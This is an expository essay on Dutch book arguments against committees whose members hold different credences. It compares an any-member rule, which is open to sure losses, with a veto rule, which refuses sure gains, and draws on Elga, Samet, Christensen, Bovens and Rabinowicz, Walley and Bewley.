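# Dutch books against committees of disagreeing subagents

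## Bets, credences and two ways for a committee to decide

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent who takes it, that together lose money whatever happens. Since Frank Ramsey's 1926 paper "Truth and Probability", philosophers have used Dutch books to argue about which degrees of belief a rational agent may have. The agent in those arguments is usually one person with one set of opinions, but an agent can also have parts that disagree, such as the directors of a company or the ministers of a government. Some philosophers picture even a single undecided mind as a committee whose members all want the same thing but assign different probabilities to the same events.

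Such a committee needs a rule for turning its members' verdicts into decisions, and the two simplest rules both have problems. If the committee accepts any bet that at least one member likes, a bookmaker can win money from it with certainty. If it accepts only bets that every member likes, it can turn down a guaranteed profit. Decision theorists disagree about how damaging these refusals are, and about whether competitive pressure would make the committee act like a single agent with a single opinion.

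### Credence as a betting price

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Prices usually link credences to bets. In the standard version, which Hájek gives in *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has credence *p* in a proposition when the agent values at *p* dollars a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Someone with credence one half that a coin will land heads values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents and, on the simplest assumption, is equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price.

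To find a bet's expected value, an agent multiplies the money gained or lost in each outcome by its credence in that outcome and adds the results. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, works through an arrangement that gains $50 if it rains and loses $4 otherwise. For an agent with credence 20% in rain, the arrangement is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4, or $6.80. Declining is worth nothing, so the agent accepts.

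This arithmetic assumes that each dollar matters as much as the last ("utility linear in dollars"). Real people don't value money this way. Hájek mentions someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home and will gamble at dreadful odds to get it. Elga makes the assumption only for convenience, since changing the numbers would give the same results on any other non-trivial scale of value. The arithmetic also assumes that placing a bet doesn't affect its outcome, which rules out a baseball player betting on a World Series in which he will play. Under both assumptions, two bets taken together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone.

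Suppose someone has credence 60% that it will rain tomorrow and 60% that it will not. This person will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one bet pays out, so the person spends $1.20, gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 40%, the bookmaker would buy the two bets instead of selling them, and the person would collect 80 cents and pay out $1. The person is safe from a sure loss only if the two credences add up to 100%, as the laws of probability require.

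By the Dutch book theorem, if any agent's betting prices break a law of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. The laws are that no probability is negative, that a logical truth has probability 1, and that the probability of one or other of two incompatible propositions is the sum of their separate probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the agent considers each bet in such a set fair, and that the loss appears only when one adds the bets up.

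In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse of the theorem, that no Dutch book exists if betting prices obey the laws of probability. Without the converse, the theorem would be a poor reason to obey those laws, because people who obeyed them might be open to a Dutch book too. When all the prices come from one probability function, each bet has an expected value of zero under that function. Because values add, any finite collection of these bets also has an expected value of zero. A collection that lost money in every case would have an expected value below zero, so none of these collections can be a Dutch book.

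Each committee member obeys the laws of probability, so by this converse each is safe from Dutch books when betting alone. Any Dutch book against the committee must therefore come from using different probability functions to decide on different bets.

### One mind as a committee

The idea of treating a single mind as a committee comes from cases where no one number fits the evidence. In Elga's example, a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers hold that this evidence is too unspecific to support 54%, 18% or any other figure as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. They think the fitting state of belief is an imprecise credence, which spans a range such as 10% to 80%.

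The usual model represents an agent with imprecise credences by a set of probability functions instead of one. According to Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities*, whatever is true of every function in the set is true of the agent. In Mahtani's example, if every function gives snow in London on New Year's Day a higher probability than snow there the following midsummer, then the agent is more confident of the New Year snow. If the functions give the New Year snow different probabilities, the question of the agent's exact credence in it has no answer. A set also contains information that a range of probabilities leaves out. For a coin of unknown bias, the probability of heads and the probability of tails may each range from 0 to 1, yet in every function the two add up to 1.

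The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) introduces such a set as a "credal committee", in which each function represents one member's opinions. It traces this picture to James Joyce, who credits it to Elga, although Elga's paper argues that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise credences. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, describes the committee as voting by unanimity, so if every function favors an action, rationality requires the agent to perform it. Defenders of imprecise credences disagree about split votes, which is where the trouble with bets begins.

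The comparison is loose, though, and Elliott warns in *How to Read a Representor* that it can mislead as easily as it helps. (The set of functions is often called a "representor".) On one prominent reading, each function is a precisification, meaning one way the agent's beliefs could be if all the vagueness were removed. Elliott compares this to a cat called Bruce, whose boundaries are slightly fuzzy. Many exact cat-shaped things, each differing slightly from the others, are candidates for what the name "Bruce" picks out, but that doesn't make Bruce a group of cats with interests of their own. Likewise, a set of probabilities need not contain agents who want anything, and precisifications have no money and cannot bargain.

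Boards and cabinets are different, since their members really are agents. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a set of probabilities represents a divided group better than any single probability function does, and that one person can be conflicted in the same way. The difference between groups and individuals does not affect some results. For example, whether a committee is certain to lose money depends on its members' probabilities and its rule, so the arithmetic is the same for a cabinet and a hesitant individual. But a prediction that the members will trade with one another or sign contracts holds only if they can do these things.

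### The two rules

Here, a committee is a composite agent that uses a fixed rule to turn its members' verdicts into choices. The members, or subagents, all aim to make money for a shared fund, but each has its own sharp credences. A member endorses a bet when it has positive expected value by that member's credences.

Under the *any-member rule*, the committee accepts a bet if at least one member endorses it. Under the *veto rule*, it accepts a bet only if every member endorses it, and otherwise keeps its present position.

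Take a committee of two, Low and High, and let H be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. Low has credence 10% in H and High has credence 80%. Suppose the committee can buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if H is true. Low favors buying the bet below 10 cents and selling it above 10 cents, while High favors buying below 80 cents and selling above 80 cents. Under the veto rule, the committee therefore buys only below 10 cents, sells only above 80 cents, and does nothing at prices in between. Hájek describes the same pattern for a single agent with an imprecise credence, where the bottom of the range is the highest price at which the agent will buy and the top is the lowest price at which the agent will sell. Under the any-member rule, the committee buys at any price below 80 cents and sells at any price above 10 cents, so a bookmaker can make a sure profit by selling it the bet at 70 cents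 and buying it back at 20 cents.

The any-member rule also resembles a proposal for single agents by the philosopher Richard Bradley, which *How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* discusses. In this proposal, an agent with imprecise credences adopts one precise probability function as a proxy when a decision comes up and abandons it afterwards. The agent acts on one function at a time, much as a committee under the any-member rule can act on one member's opinion. But the agent may turn down a bet that is favorable according to another function in the set, whereas the committee accepts any bet that at least one member endorses.

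For single bets on H, two members, Low at 10% and High at 80%, are enough to represent the whole range of credences between them. The expected value of such a bet is linear in the credence in H, so its highest and lowest values over the range lie at the two ends. If Low and High agree on whether to endorse a bet on H, a member with any credence in between would agree with them.

### Bets A and B

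Elga's argument turns on two bets:

- **Bet A** loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The bookmaker offers Bet A first and Bet B immediately after the agent has decided about Bet A. The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming, and learns nothing about H in the meantime. For an agent with credence *p* in H, Bet A is worth −10*p* + 15(1 − *p*), which comes to 15 − 25*p*. This is positive when *p* is below 60%. Bet B is worth 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 25*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* is above 40%. The members of the committee value the bets as follows, in dollars:

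| Member | Credence in H | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | +12.50 | −7.50 | +5 |
| High | 80% | −5 | +10 | +5 |

The last column does not depend on anyone's credence because, whatever the weather, one bet wins $15 and the other loses $10, for a certain gain of $5. Low would most like to take Bet A alone, and High would most like to take Bet B alone, but both prefer taking both bets to taking neither.

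The committee's members disagree about each bet. Under the veto rule, the committee declines both and misses out on a sure $5, which no perfectly rational agent would do, according to Elga. Under the any-member rule, it accepts both and collects the $5, but it would also accept the opposite side of both bets and be certain to lose $5. An agent with one sharp credence never declines both bets, since no number is both above 60% and below 40%. At 50%, for example, each bet has an expected value of $2.50, so the agent takes both.

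### Sure losses, refused gains and bad bets

Three ways an agent can do badly with bets are easily confused. The agent can accept a sure loss, as the victim of a Dutch book does. It can refuse a sure gain by turning down each of several bets that together would have made money whatever happened. Or it can make bad bets without doing either of these things.

Elga treats the sure gain from Bets A and B as the mirror image of a Dutch book. Whether an agent passes up a sure gain or accepts a sure loss, another available choice would have turned out better in every possible outcome. The agent who accepted the Dutch book could have bet nothing, and the committee that refused $5 could have taken both bets. But an agent can easily have one failing without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books says that an agent can always prevent a sure loss by refusing to bet.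 Hájek makes a similar point about an agent whose credence in everything spans the whole range from 0 to 1. This agent would never pay anything for a $1 bet or sell one for less than a dollar, so it is immune to every Dutch book. Under the veto rule, it would also turn down Bets A and B and every other pair like them.

Accepting a sure loss is not always a mistake. When every option involves a loss, a sensible agent takes the smallest. In a dispute that Hájek recounts, Patrick Maher argued that it is irrational to choose a dominated act, one that does worse than some available alternative whatever happens. By that standard, the person who lost 20 cents betting on the rain and the committee that declined $5 were both irrational, although only the person has less money than before.

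An agent can bet badly without being open to a Dutch book. Suppose that High acts alone, declines Bet A, accepts Bet B, and loses $10 because tomorrow is dry. The committee under the veto rule refused a sure gain, but it keeps all its money and ends up $10 ahead of High. Yet High's credences obey the laws of probability, so High is not open to a Dutch book and would never refuse a sure gain. High either judged the weather badly or was unlucky. Such mistakes can cost far more than a Dutch book does. Hájek remarks that it is better to lose a penny for certain than to run a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Anyone can find the committee's mistake before the first offer by adding up Bets A and B, which shows that declining both is worse than accepting both. But they have to wait for the weather to learn that Bet B was a bad bet for High.

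## Accepting any bet that one member endorses

To win money with certainty from a committee under the any-member rule, a bookmaker can offer it the opposite side of each of Elga's bets:

- **Bet A\*** wins $10 if H is true and loses $15 otherwise.
- **Bet B\*** loses $15 if H is true and wins $10 otherwise.

High values A\* at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, or $5, and endorses it. Low values B\* at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15, or $7.50, and endorses that. The committee therefore accepts both bets. If it rains, the committee wins $10 on A\* and loses $15 on B\*. If it stays dry, the committee loses $15 on A\* and wins $10 on B\*, so it loses $5 overall in either case.

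Taking A\* amounts to paying $15 for a ticket that pays $25 if H is true, and taking B\* amounts to selling the same ticket for $10. The committee buys at 60 cents per dollar of payout and sells at 40 cents, and no single credence could make both trades favorable.

The members value the possible combinations as follows, in dollars:

| Committee takes | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |
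| A\* alone | −12.50 | +5 |
| B\* alone | +7.50 | −10 |
| Both bets | −5 | −5 |

Both members would rather take neither bet than both. But High expects adding A\* to improve the committee's position by $5 whether or not Low takes B\*, and Low expects adding B\* to improve it by $7.50 whatever High does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a choice that is better whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both make it. Unlike the players in the usual version, Low and High want the same thing, and their dilemma comes entirely from their different credences.

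### Why different priors are enough

More generally, when every member has sharp credences, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the committee if and only if at least two members have different priors.

If two members have different priors, there is some proposition X to which one gives probability *p* and the other a higher probability *q*. The bookmaker picks prices *a* and *b* between *p* and *q*, with *a* lower than *b*. He sells the committee a $1 bet on X for *b*, which the more confident member endorses because *b* is below *q*. He then buys the same bet back for *a*, which the less confident member endorses because *a* is above *p*. The payouts cancel, so the committee loses *b* − *a*. Against Low and High, he can make almost 70 cents on each dollar of stake.

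If all the members instead share a prior, the committee bets as a single agent with that prior would, so by the converse of the Dutch book theorem, no set of bets it accepts guarantees it a loss.

Even a tiny disagreement allows arbitrage, meaning profit without risk. If one member's credence is 50% and another's is 51%, the bookmaker can make nearly a cent on each dollar of stake, and only trading costs would protect the committee. Feinberg and Scarsini (2003), in *Rate of Arbitrage and Reconciled Beliefs*, suggest that such a group may want to reconcile its members' beliefs into a single probability distribution, and they give a formula for the one that minimizes the maximal expected rate of arbitrage.

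### Members who have more than one prior

A member of the committee may also be undecided. Suppose each member has a set of priors and endorses a bet only when it has positive expected value under every prior in that set, while the committee still accepts any bet that one member endorses. Members can then differ without exposing the committee to a guaranteed loss. If Low's credence in H ranges from 10% to 50% and High's from 40% to 80%, the committee buys bets on H only below 40 cents and sells them only above 50 cents, so a bookmaker can't profit by buying bets from the committee and selling them back.

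The committee is vulnerable to a Dutch book only when its members' sets have no prior in common. In *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, Samet (1998) proved the central result for a finite number of possible states of the world and for sets that are closed (they include their own boundaries) and convex (they include every weighted average of their elements). Such sets have no prior in common exactly when the members could make a bet among themselves that each member expects to profit from under every prior in that member's set. The bet only moves money between members, so their payoffs add up to zero in every state.

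With two members, the proof is geometric. If their closed convex sets of priors don't overlap, a flat surface separates them. The equation of that surface gives the payoffs of a bet that has positive expected value for every prior on one side and negative expected value for every prior on the other. One member therefore takes the bet, and the other takes its opposite.

An outside bookmaker can turn Samet's bet into a Dutch book. Each member's lowest valuation of the bet is above zero, so the bookmaker can charge every member a small fee and leave the bet attractive to all of them. Without the fees, the members' payoffs add up to zero, so the committee as a whole loses the fees whatever happens.

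Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, reach the same condition by studying prices. They assume that an agent who accepts each of two small gambles also accepts both together. They then prove that an agent is safe from sure losses exactly when some probability distribution gives every gamble the agent accepts an expected value of at least zero. An outsider can also combine gambles that different agents accept, and so can treat the whole market as one "representative agent". The distributions that support this agent's choices are those that all the real agents share. If they share none, the outsider can make a sure profit. If each agent has exactly one distribution, these must all be the same to prevent a sure profit.

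These distributions combine an agent's beliefs with how much the agent values an extra dollar in each state. A farmer whose crop needs rain and a hotel owner who needs sunshine might therefore post the same price for a bet on rain while disagreeing about how likely rain is. Low and High bet for the same fund and value an extra dollar equally in every state, so their prices reflect only their credences.

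A committee of three or more can be made to lose money for certain even if every pair of members has a prior in common. Suppose that tomorrow will be rainy, snowy or dry. One member is sure only that rain has a probability of at least 40%, another is sure only that snow does, and the third is sure only that dry weather does. The first two can both accept 45% for rain, 45% for snow and 10% for dry weather, and the other pairs can agree in the same way. But no prior suits all three members, because its probabilities would add up to at least 120%. A bookmaker can sell each member, for 39 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if that member's kind of weather arrives. The committee then spends $1.17 and gets $1 back whatever the weather.

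Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999), in *Sharing Beliefs*, describe a "grey area" between agreement and disagreement. People in it have different sets of priors but share at least one, so they have no reason to bet against each other. If people have sharp credences, any difference in those credences gives them a reason to bet. Billot and colleagues therefore count the rarity of betting among real people as evidence against the sharp model.

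With infinitely many possible states, Samet's equivalence can fail without further assumptions. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, recover an equivalence by using a weaker kind of bet, which no player ever expects to lose and some player in some state expects to win. But the absence of such bets is no longer equivalent to having a common prior. They construct two examples in which the players' sets of priors have the same intersection, but only one of the examples allows such a bet. The result for sharp members still holds with infinitely many states, because any two different priors disagree about some proposition, and a bookmaker needs only one such proposition.

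### The shared fund

The bookmaker's profit hurts the committee because its members share their money. If Low and High each bet with their own money, High wins $10 and Low loses $15 when it rains, while High loses $15 and Low wins $10 when it doesn't. The bookmaker still makes $5, but neither member is certain to lose, and each has made a bet that looks good by its own credences. A Dutch book against a group therefore requires disagreeing members who share a fund and can each commit the fund's money alone.

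Ryder extended the Dutch book argument beyond a single agent in *Consequences of a simple extension of the dutch book argument* (1981). In 1991, Donald Gillies used a Dutch book against social groups to introduce "intersubjective" probability, which belongs to a group instead of a person. Kopec (2017), in *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, repaired Gillies's argument and examined what further assumptions it would need to guide how groups of inquirers ought to behave. Kopec concluded that the resulting norms apply to fewer groups than Gillies had intended.

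Members can also protect a shared fund without changing their minds. In *Group level interpretations of probability*, Rowbottom treats a group's degrees of belief as betting rates that the members have agreed on, whatever each of them believes. Low and High could agree to buy and sell bets on H at 50 cents, and no bookmaker could then exploit their disagreement.

David Christensen drew a different lesson from group Dutch books in 1991. Easwaran and Stern discuss his example at length in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. Christensen's credence in rain is 25% and his wife's is 50%. A bookmaker bets him $1 against his $3 that it will rain, and bets her $2 against her $2 that it won't. Each considers their own bet fair. If it rains, he pays $3 and she collects $2. If it stays dry, he collects $1 and she pays $2. The couple loses $1 either way.

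Christensen thinks it obvious that a husband and wife may reasonably disagree about the weather, even if they share a bank account. His target is a Dutch book argument about one person at two times, which philosophers use to argue that people must revise their credences by a fixed rule when they learn something new. He argues that if a sure loss doesn't show that the spouses' credences ought to fit together, it doesn't show that one person's credences on Monday and Tuesday ought to either.

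Rowbottom replied that a couple who could easily talk to each other but kept losing joint money to bookmakers would hardly be rational. Easwaran and Stern mostly agree, but they think the pressure to agree arises only when people share a goal and can coordinate. Suppose the couple is buying dinner. If she expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic while he expects rain and buys a roast, they have wasted money on a meal they won't eat and should have talked first. But if they meet a bookmaker in the parking lot before they go in, their different opinions about rain have nothing to do with the shopping trip, and Easwaran and Stern see no need for them to agree.

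They apply the same test to politics. Paul and Mitch are congressmen from the same party. Paul's credence that the stock market will rise is 2/3, and Mitch's is 1/3. Each ties the party's fortunes to his own forecast, so that the party gains one point in the polls if he is right and loses two if he is wrong. Exactly one of them will be right, so the party loses one point overall. Paul and Mitch should have coordinated. But a rival politician who took Mitch's side of the gamble would have no reason to protect Paul's party, and a donor legally barred from discussing strategy with Paul could not coordinate with him.

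Low and High share a goal by definition, so their case depends on whether they can coordinate. Easwaran and Stern argue that they need a joint credence as well as a joint plan for betting. People who plan in advance don't know which choices each of them will face, so they have to settle what ratio of possible gain to possible loss is worth accepting, and a credence supplies this ratio. Easwaran and Stern allow that one could call it an "institutional" credence and let each member keep a private one, although they doubt that the two are entirely separate. If members can keep private credences, Christensen is still right that Low may go on believing 10%, but Low shouldn't bet the shared fund on that credence alone.

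In *Should we agree?*, Pettigrew (2022) objects that a single losing sequence of bets proves little, because the same credences might do well enough in other decisions to make up for the loss. He considers all the decisions each member might face, weighted by their likelihood. Under certain assumptions about those likelihoods, he shows that if a group's credences don't fit together, some alternative credences that do fit together give the group a higher expected total payoff in every possible state of the world.

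For example, suppose Low and High are each offered one $1 bet on H, at a price drawn at random between zero and $1. Each buys if the price is below his or her credence. Averaged over the prices, a member with credence *p* gains *p* − *p*²/2 dollars if it rains and loses *p*²/2 dollars if it doesn't. With their present credences, the two together gain 57.5 cents on average if it rains and lose 32.5 cents if it doesn't. If both had credence 45%, they would gain 69.75 cents or lose 20.25 cents, so they would be 12.25 cents better off whether or not it rains.

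This is a better argument for agreement than a single loss to a bookmaker, but it depends on which offers are likely. If every price were below 10 cents, both members would buy with either set of credences, and agreeing would gain them nothing. The argument also doesn't settle which credence they should share. Each member would most like both to adopt its own, which is 10% for Low and 80% for High.

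### The hats puzzle

*Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011) describes a search for a Dutch book against people who have the same prior, the same goal and no faults in their reasoning. These people's credences differ only because they see different things, whereas a reader might suspect that one spouse in Christensen's couple is too gloomy or started from a poor prior.

Three people share a fund, and each can bet from it independently. In the dark, each puts on a hat, which is black or white according to the toss of a fair coin. Six of the eight possible combinations include both colors, so everyone's credence that the hats are mixed is 3/4. A bookmaker charges the group $3 for a bet that pays $4 if the hats are mixed. Then the lights come on, and each person sees the other two hats but not their own.

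At least one person must now see two hats of the same color. For that person, the hats are mixed only if the unseen hat is the other color, so their credence that the hats are mixed falls to 1/2. The bookmaker offers to buy the $4 bet back for $2, which this person considers fair. If someone sells, the payouts cancel and the group has lost $1.

The bookmaker's plan fails because he can't be sure that anyone will sell. Suppose Alice sees a matching pair, and the other two, Barbara and Carol, will offer to sell if they see one too. If the hats are mixed, Barbara and Carol each see one hat of each color, know that selling would lose money, and don't offer. Alice's offer would then be the only one, and the group would receive $2 and pay out $4. If all the hats match, Barbara and Carol will offer to sell anyway, and the group will earn $2 without Alice's help. So her offer makes a difference only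 when the bet loses. By her credences, the group's expected gain is ½ × (−2) + ½ × 2 = $0 if she offers and ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = $1 if she doesn't.

But Barbara and Carol can reason in the same way, and if nobody offers, nobody earns the $2 when the hats match. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Offering whenever one sees a matching pair isn't an equilibrium, since Alice does better by not offering. Never offering is an equilibrium, because if the others never offer, Alice's offer has an expected value of zero. Always offering, regardless of what one sees, is also an equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the others won't offer, a player who sees two different hats would be foolish to offer, since doing so could only cause a loss.

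In an earlier paper, *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (2009), Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish being willing to bet from making a binding announcement that one is willing. They imagine someone who has credence 1/2 that it will snow at noon tomorrow, and who could ask a friend to drive into town in the morning and place an even bet on snow. Snow usually follows a cold night, and after a cold night the friend's car probably won't start. Although the bet is fair, asking the friend to place it is a mistake, because the friend will tend to place it only when it is going to lose.

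They also consider a bookmaker who makes the second bet slightly more attractive. Players who see a matching pair should then offer to sell with some probability *p* between 0 and 1. If the group has to pay out only $3.90 on that bet, *p* solves 2*p* − *p*² = 0.05, so it is about 2.5%, and the bookmaker usually won't get his second bet.

Low and High can't escape in this way. High is the only member who would ever take A\*, so High's endorsement takes effect whether it rains or not, and the same goes for Low and B\*. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that a Dutch book works when only one member could take the bet, as with Christensen's couple. If a committee applied the any-member rule automatically, a Dutch book would also work in the hats case once the bookmaker made both bets slightly favorable, because the bets would be placed based on the members' credences and Alice would have no chance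 to stay back.

### The same rule in economics

Economists have studied the any-member rule as a model of how one person chooses. In Lehrer and Teper's 2011 theory of "justifiable preferences", a person has a set of priors and ranks one option at least as high as another if at least one prior gives it at least as high an expected value. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) explain in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* that such preferences are complete, meaning the person can rank any two options, but need not be transitive, so the person may rank X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z without ranking X at least as high as Z.

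The reversed bets show how transitivity fails. The committee ranks A\* at least as high as no bets, because High does. It ranks A\* and B\* together at least as high as A\* alone, because Low does. Transitivity would then require it to rank both bets at least as high as no bets, but together they are certain to lose $5. The bookmaker gets the committee to accept both by offering them one at a time, since a member endorses each step.

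Nakamura and Yanagita treat this rule as one case of a broader model, in which a person has several selves, each with its own set of priors. A self ranks one option at least as high as another only if all its priors agree, and the person adopts any ranking that at least one self holds. If each self has just one prior, the result is justifiable preferences. If there is only one self, the result is the economist Truman Bewley's unanimity model, which corresponds to the veto rule.

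They also study a weaker form of transitivity. If a person ranks a guaranteed sum at least as high as some gamble, and that gamble at least as high as another guaranteed sum, they must rank the first sum at least as high as the second. Low and High violate this condition because they will swap a guaranteed $0 for A\*, and then A\* for a guaranteed loss of $5. Nakamura and Yanagita prove that the condition holds exactly when every two selves share a prior. If each self has only one prior, all the priors must therefore be identical, which agrees with the Dutch book result.

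When selves have more than one prior, the condition doesn't rule out every Dutch book. The three members who disagree about rain, snow and dry weather satisfy it, because any two of them share a prior. The bookmaker can still exploit them, but he needs three steps instead of two.

### Netting off existing bets

Anyone who compared A\* and B\* would see that together they lose money. An obvious remedy is for the committee to net each new bet against the bets it already holds, but just telling the members what it holds does not prevent the loss. Once the committee has A\*, Low values the committee's position at −$12.50. Adding B\* would raise that to −$5, so Low still endorses B\* to recover some of the expected loss from High's bet.

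The committee could instead refuse any bet that would complete a certain loss. It would then keep A\* and turn down B\*, but the committee would do the reverse if the bookmaker had offered B\* first. The order of the offers therefore determines which member's opinion the committee acts on, and the committee ends up with a bet that the other member thinks is terrible.

The bookmaker can also easily evade a ban on guaranteed losses by adding to B\* a $6 prize that pays out if a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row, about a one-in-a-million chance. The two bets together then no longer lose money in every case, but both members still value the pair at almost exactly −$5.

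The committee would do better to accept a new bet only if at least one member prefers the resulting total position to having no bets. Neither Low nor High prefers A\* and B\* together to no bets, with or without the coin prize. Under this test, no series of bets can leave the committee with a certain loss, because every member would value that total below zero.

But a bookmaker could still take back what the committee has won. Suppose the committee has accepted Elga's original Bets A and B, which together guarantee it $5. The bookmaker now offers A\* and B\* at half their size. After each bet, at least one member still prefers the committee's total position to having no bets, so the committee accepts both, and its guaranteed winnings fall to $2.50. To prevent this, the committee would have to compare each new total with its earlier positions as well as with having no bets. Members who bet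 separately from a shared fund, like Christensen and his wife in the shop, would have to consult each other before every bet.

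## Accepting only bets that every member endorses

The veto rule protects the committee from the bookmaker who exploited it under the any-member rule. Low vetoes Bet A\* because it values that bet at −$12.50, and High vetoes Bet B\* because it values that one at −$10, so the committee takes neither bet and loses nothing.

No other set of bets would work either. Suppose the committee has accepted several bets, one at a time, and consider any one member, say Low. Low endorsed every bet, so each has a positive expected value by Low's credences. Expected values add, so the whole collection does too. A Dutch book would have a negative expected value, so this collection can't be one.

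The same reasoning applies to High, so every member prefers the committee's total position to having no bets. But the committee needs only one member with a veto over every bet to rule out a sure loss. If Low and High instead took turns in charge, a bookmaker could make a sure profit by selling to the committee on High's day and buying back on Low's.

### Bets offered after new evidence

Suppose a bookmaker tries to do better by offering some bets in the afternoon and others after the evening weather forecast. The members update by conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, so after learning E, a member's credence in H becomes its old credence in H given E. If both members think the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains, a forecast of rain raises Low's credence from 10% to about 31% and High's from 80% to about 94%. A forecast of dry weather instead lowers Low's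 credence to about 3% and High's to 50%.

The committee is still safe. In the afternoon, Low can treat a bet that the bookmaker will offer only after a forecast of rain as a bet that someone will call off if the forecast is dry. Its expected value is then the probability of a rain forecast multiplied by the value Low will give the bet after hearing that forecast. Low will endorse the bet in the evening only if the second number is positive, so the product can't be negative. In symbols, let *X* be the total payoff of the afternoon bets and *Y*ᵢ the total payoff of the bets accepted after forecast *E*ᵢ. By Low's afternoon credences, the expected value of the bookmaker's whole scheme is

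E[*X*] + Σᵢ P(*E*ᵢ) × E[*Y*ᵢ | *E*ᵢ].

None of these terms is negative, so the scheme can't guarantee a loss. For example, the committee might buy a $1 bet on H for 9 cents in the afternoon. To be sure of a profit, the bookmaker would have to buy it back for less than 9 cents after either forecast. But the committee will sell only above 94 cents if rain is forecast and above 50 cents if dry weather is forecast.

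### Walley's two prices

The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability on the gap between buying and selling prices. As Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Walley calls an agent's highest buying price for a gamble its "lower prevision" and the lowest selling price its "upper prevision". If the two prices are equal for every gamble, the agent has ordinary sharp credences.

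Walley first requires that an agent's prices avoid sure loss. In Miranda's example, a game show contestant named Jack is about to draw a ball from an urn. He will pay €5,000 for a prize worth €10,000 if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. He will also pay €5,500 for a second prize worth nothing if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and €9,000 if it is black. If he bought both, he would spend €10,500 and get back at most €10,000. A stronger requirement, coherence, also rules out a buying price lower than the agent's other prices imply.

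Prices are coherent exactly when some set of probability functions generates them, with each buying price equal to the lowest expected value that any function in the set gives the gamble. Coherent prices are therefore the prices that some committee, perhaps a very large one, would set under the veto rule. Low and High set these, in dollars:

| Gamble | Committee buys below | Committee sells above |
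|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −5 (High's value) | 12.50 (Low's value) |
| Bet B | −7.50 (Low's value) | 10 (High's value) |
| Both bets together | 5 | 5 |

A negative buying price means that someone would have to pay the committee to take the bet. The committee would want more than $5 to take Bet A and more than $7.50 to take Bet B, yet it would pay almost $5 for the two together. Walley's theory allows this because its axiom of "superlinearity" requires only that the buying price of a package be at least the sum of the buying prices of its parts, and it may be much more. The most pessimistic member sets each price. That member is High for Bet A and Low for Bet B, but neither expects to lose money on the two bets combined.

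### Bewley's status quo

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. The veto committee has such preferences because its members disagree about whether Bet A is better than nothing. Economists usually assume that preferences are complete. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley drops that assumption and adds an "inertia assumption", which says that an agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo.

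Without inertia, incomplete preferences would give the committee little protection. The committee does not rank Bet A\* against no bets, so it might take Bet A\*. It also does not rank A\* alone against A\* and B\* together, so it might then add Bet B\* and lose $5 for certain. Inertia prevents the committee from taking Bet A\* in the first place because Low objects.

Transitivity also explains why inertia keeps the committee safe. Nakamura and Yanagita note that unanimous preferences are transitive, so if every member prefers each new position to the last, every member prefers the final position to the first. No member prefers a certain loss to no bets, so the committee never accepts a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

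### Elga's argument against refusing both bets

Elga's Bets A and B illustrate a drawback of this protection. Elga sets three conditions before asking how a rational agent would respond to the bets.

Elga assumes that the agent knows about both offers from the start, and so can see the sure gain, and that its opinion about H doesn't change. If that opinion could change, even an agent with sharp credences could sensibly refuse both bets. Someone with credence 70% in rain would decline Bet A, and if a forecast of dry weather then lowered that credence to 37%, would decline Bet B as well. Elga also assumes that the agent cares only about money and that its utility is linear in dollars, so dislike of gambling can't explain a refusal.

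Elga's main premise is that under these conditions a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets. The agent need not accept both, since High values Bet B alone at $10 and prefers it to the certain $5 from taking both bets.

The veto committee violates this requirement. High vetoes Bet A and Low vetoes Bet B, so the committee accepts neither. Low would veto Bet B even if the committee had already accepted Bet A, because Low values Bet A alone at $12.50 and the two bets together at only $5.

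Yet if the bookmaker offered the two bets as a single package, both members would endorse it. They would also choose both bets if they could take Bet A, Bet B, both or neither. High objects to Bet A alone and Low to Bet B alone, so taking both is the only option that both members prefer to taking neither. The committee misses out on the $5 because it votes on the bets separately.

Any disagreement between members can produce such a case. If one member has credence *p* in a proposition and another has a higher credence *q*, someone can offer to sell the committee a $1 bet on it for slightly more than *p* and buy the bet back for slightly less than *q*. The first member vetoes the purchase and the second vetoes the sale, so the committee turns down a sure gain of nearly *q* − *p*, as much as a bookmaker could take from it under the any-member rule.

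### Permissive rules and strict rules

Anyone who thinks a perfectly rational agent can have imprecise credences has to explain how such credences guide choices, and Elga argues that no explanation works.

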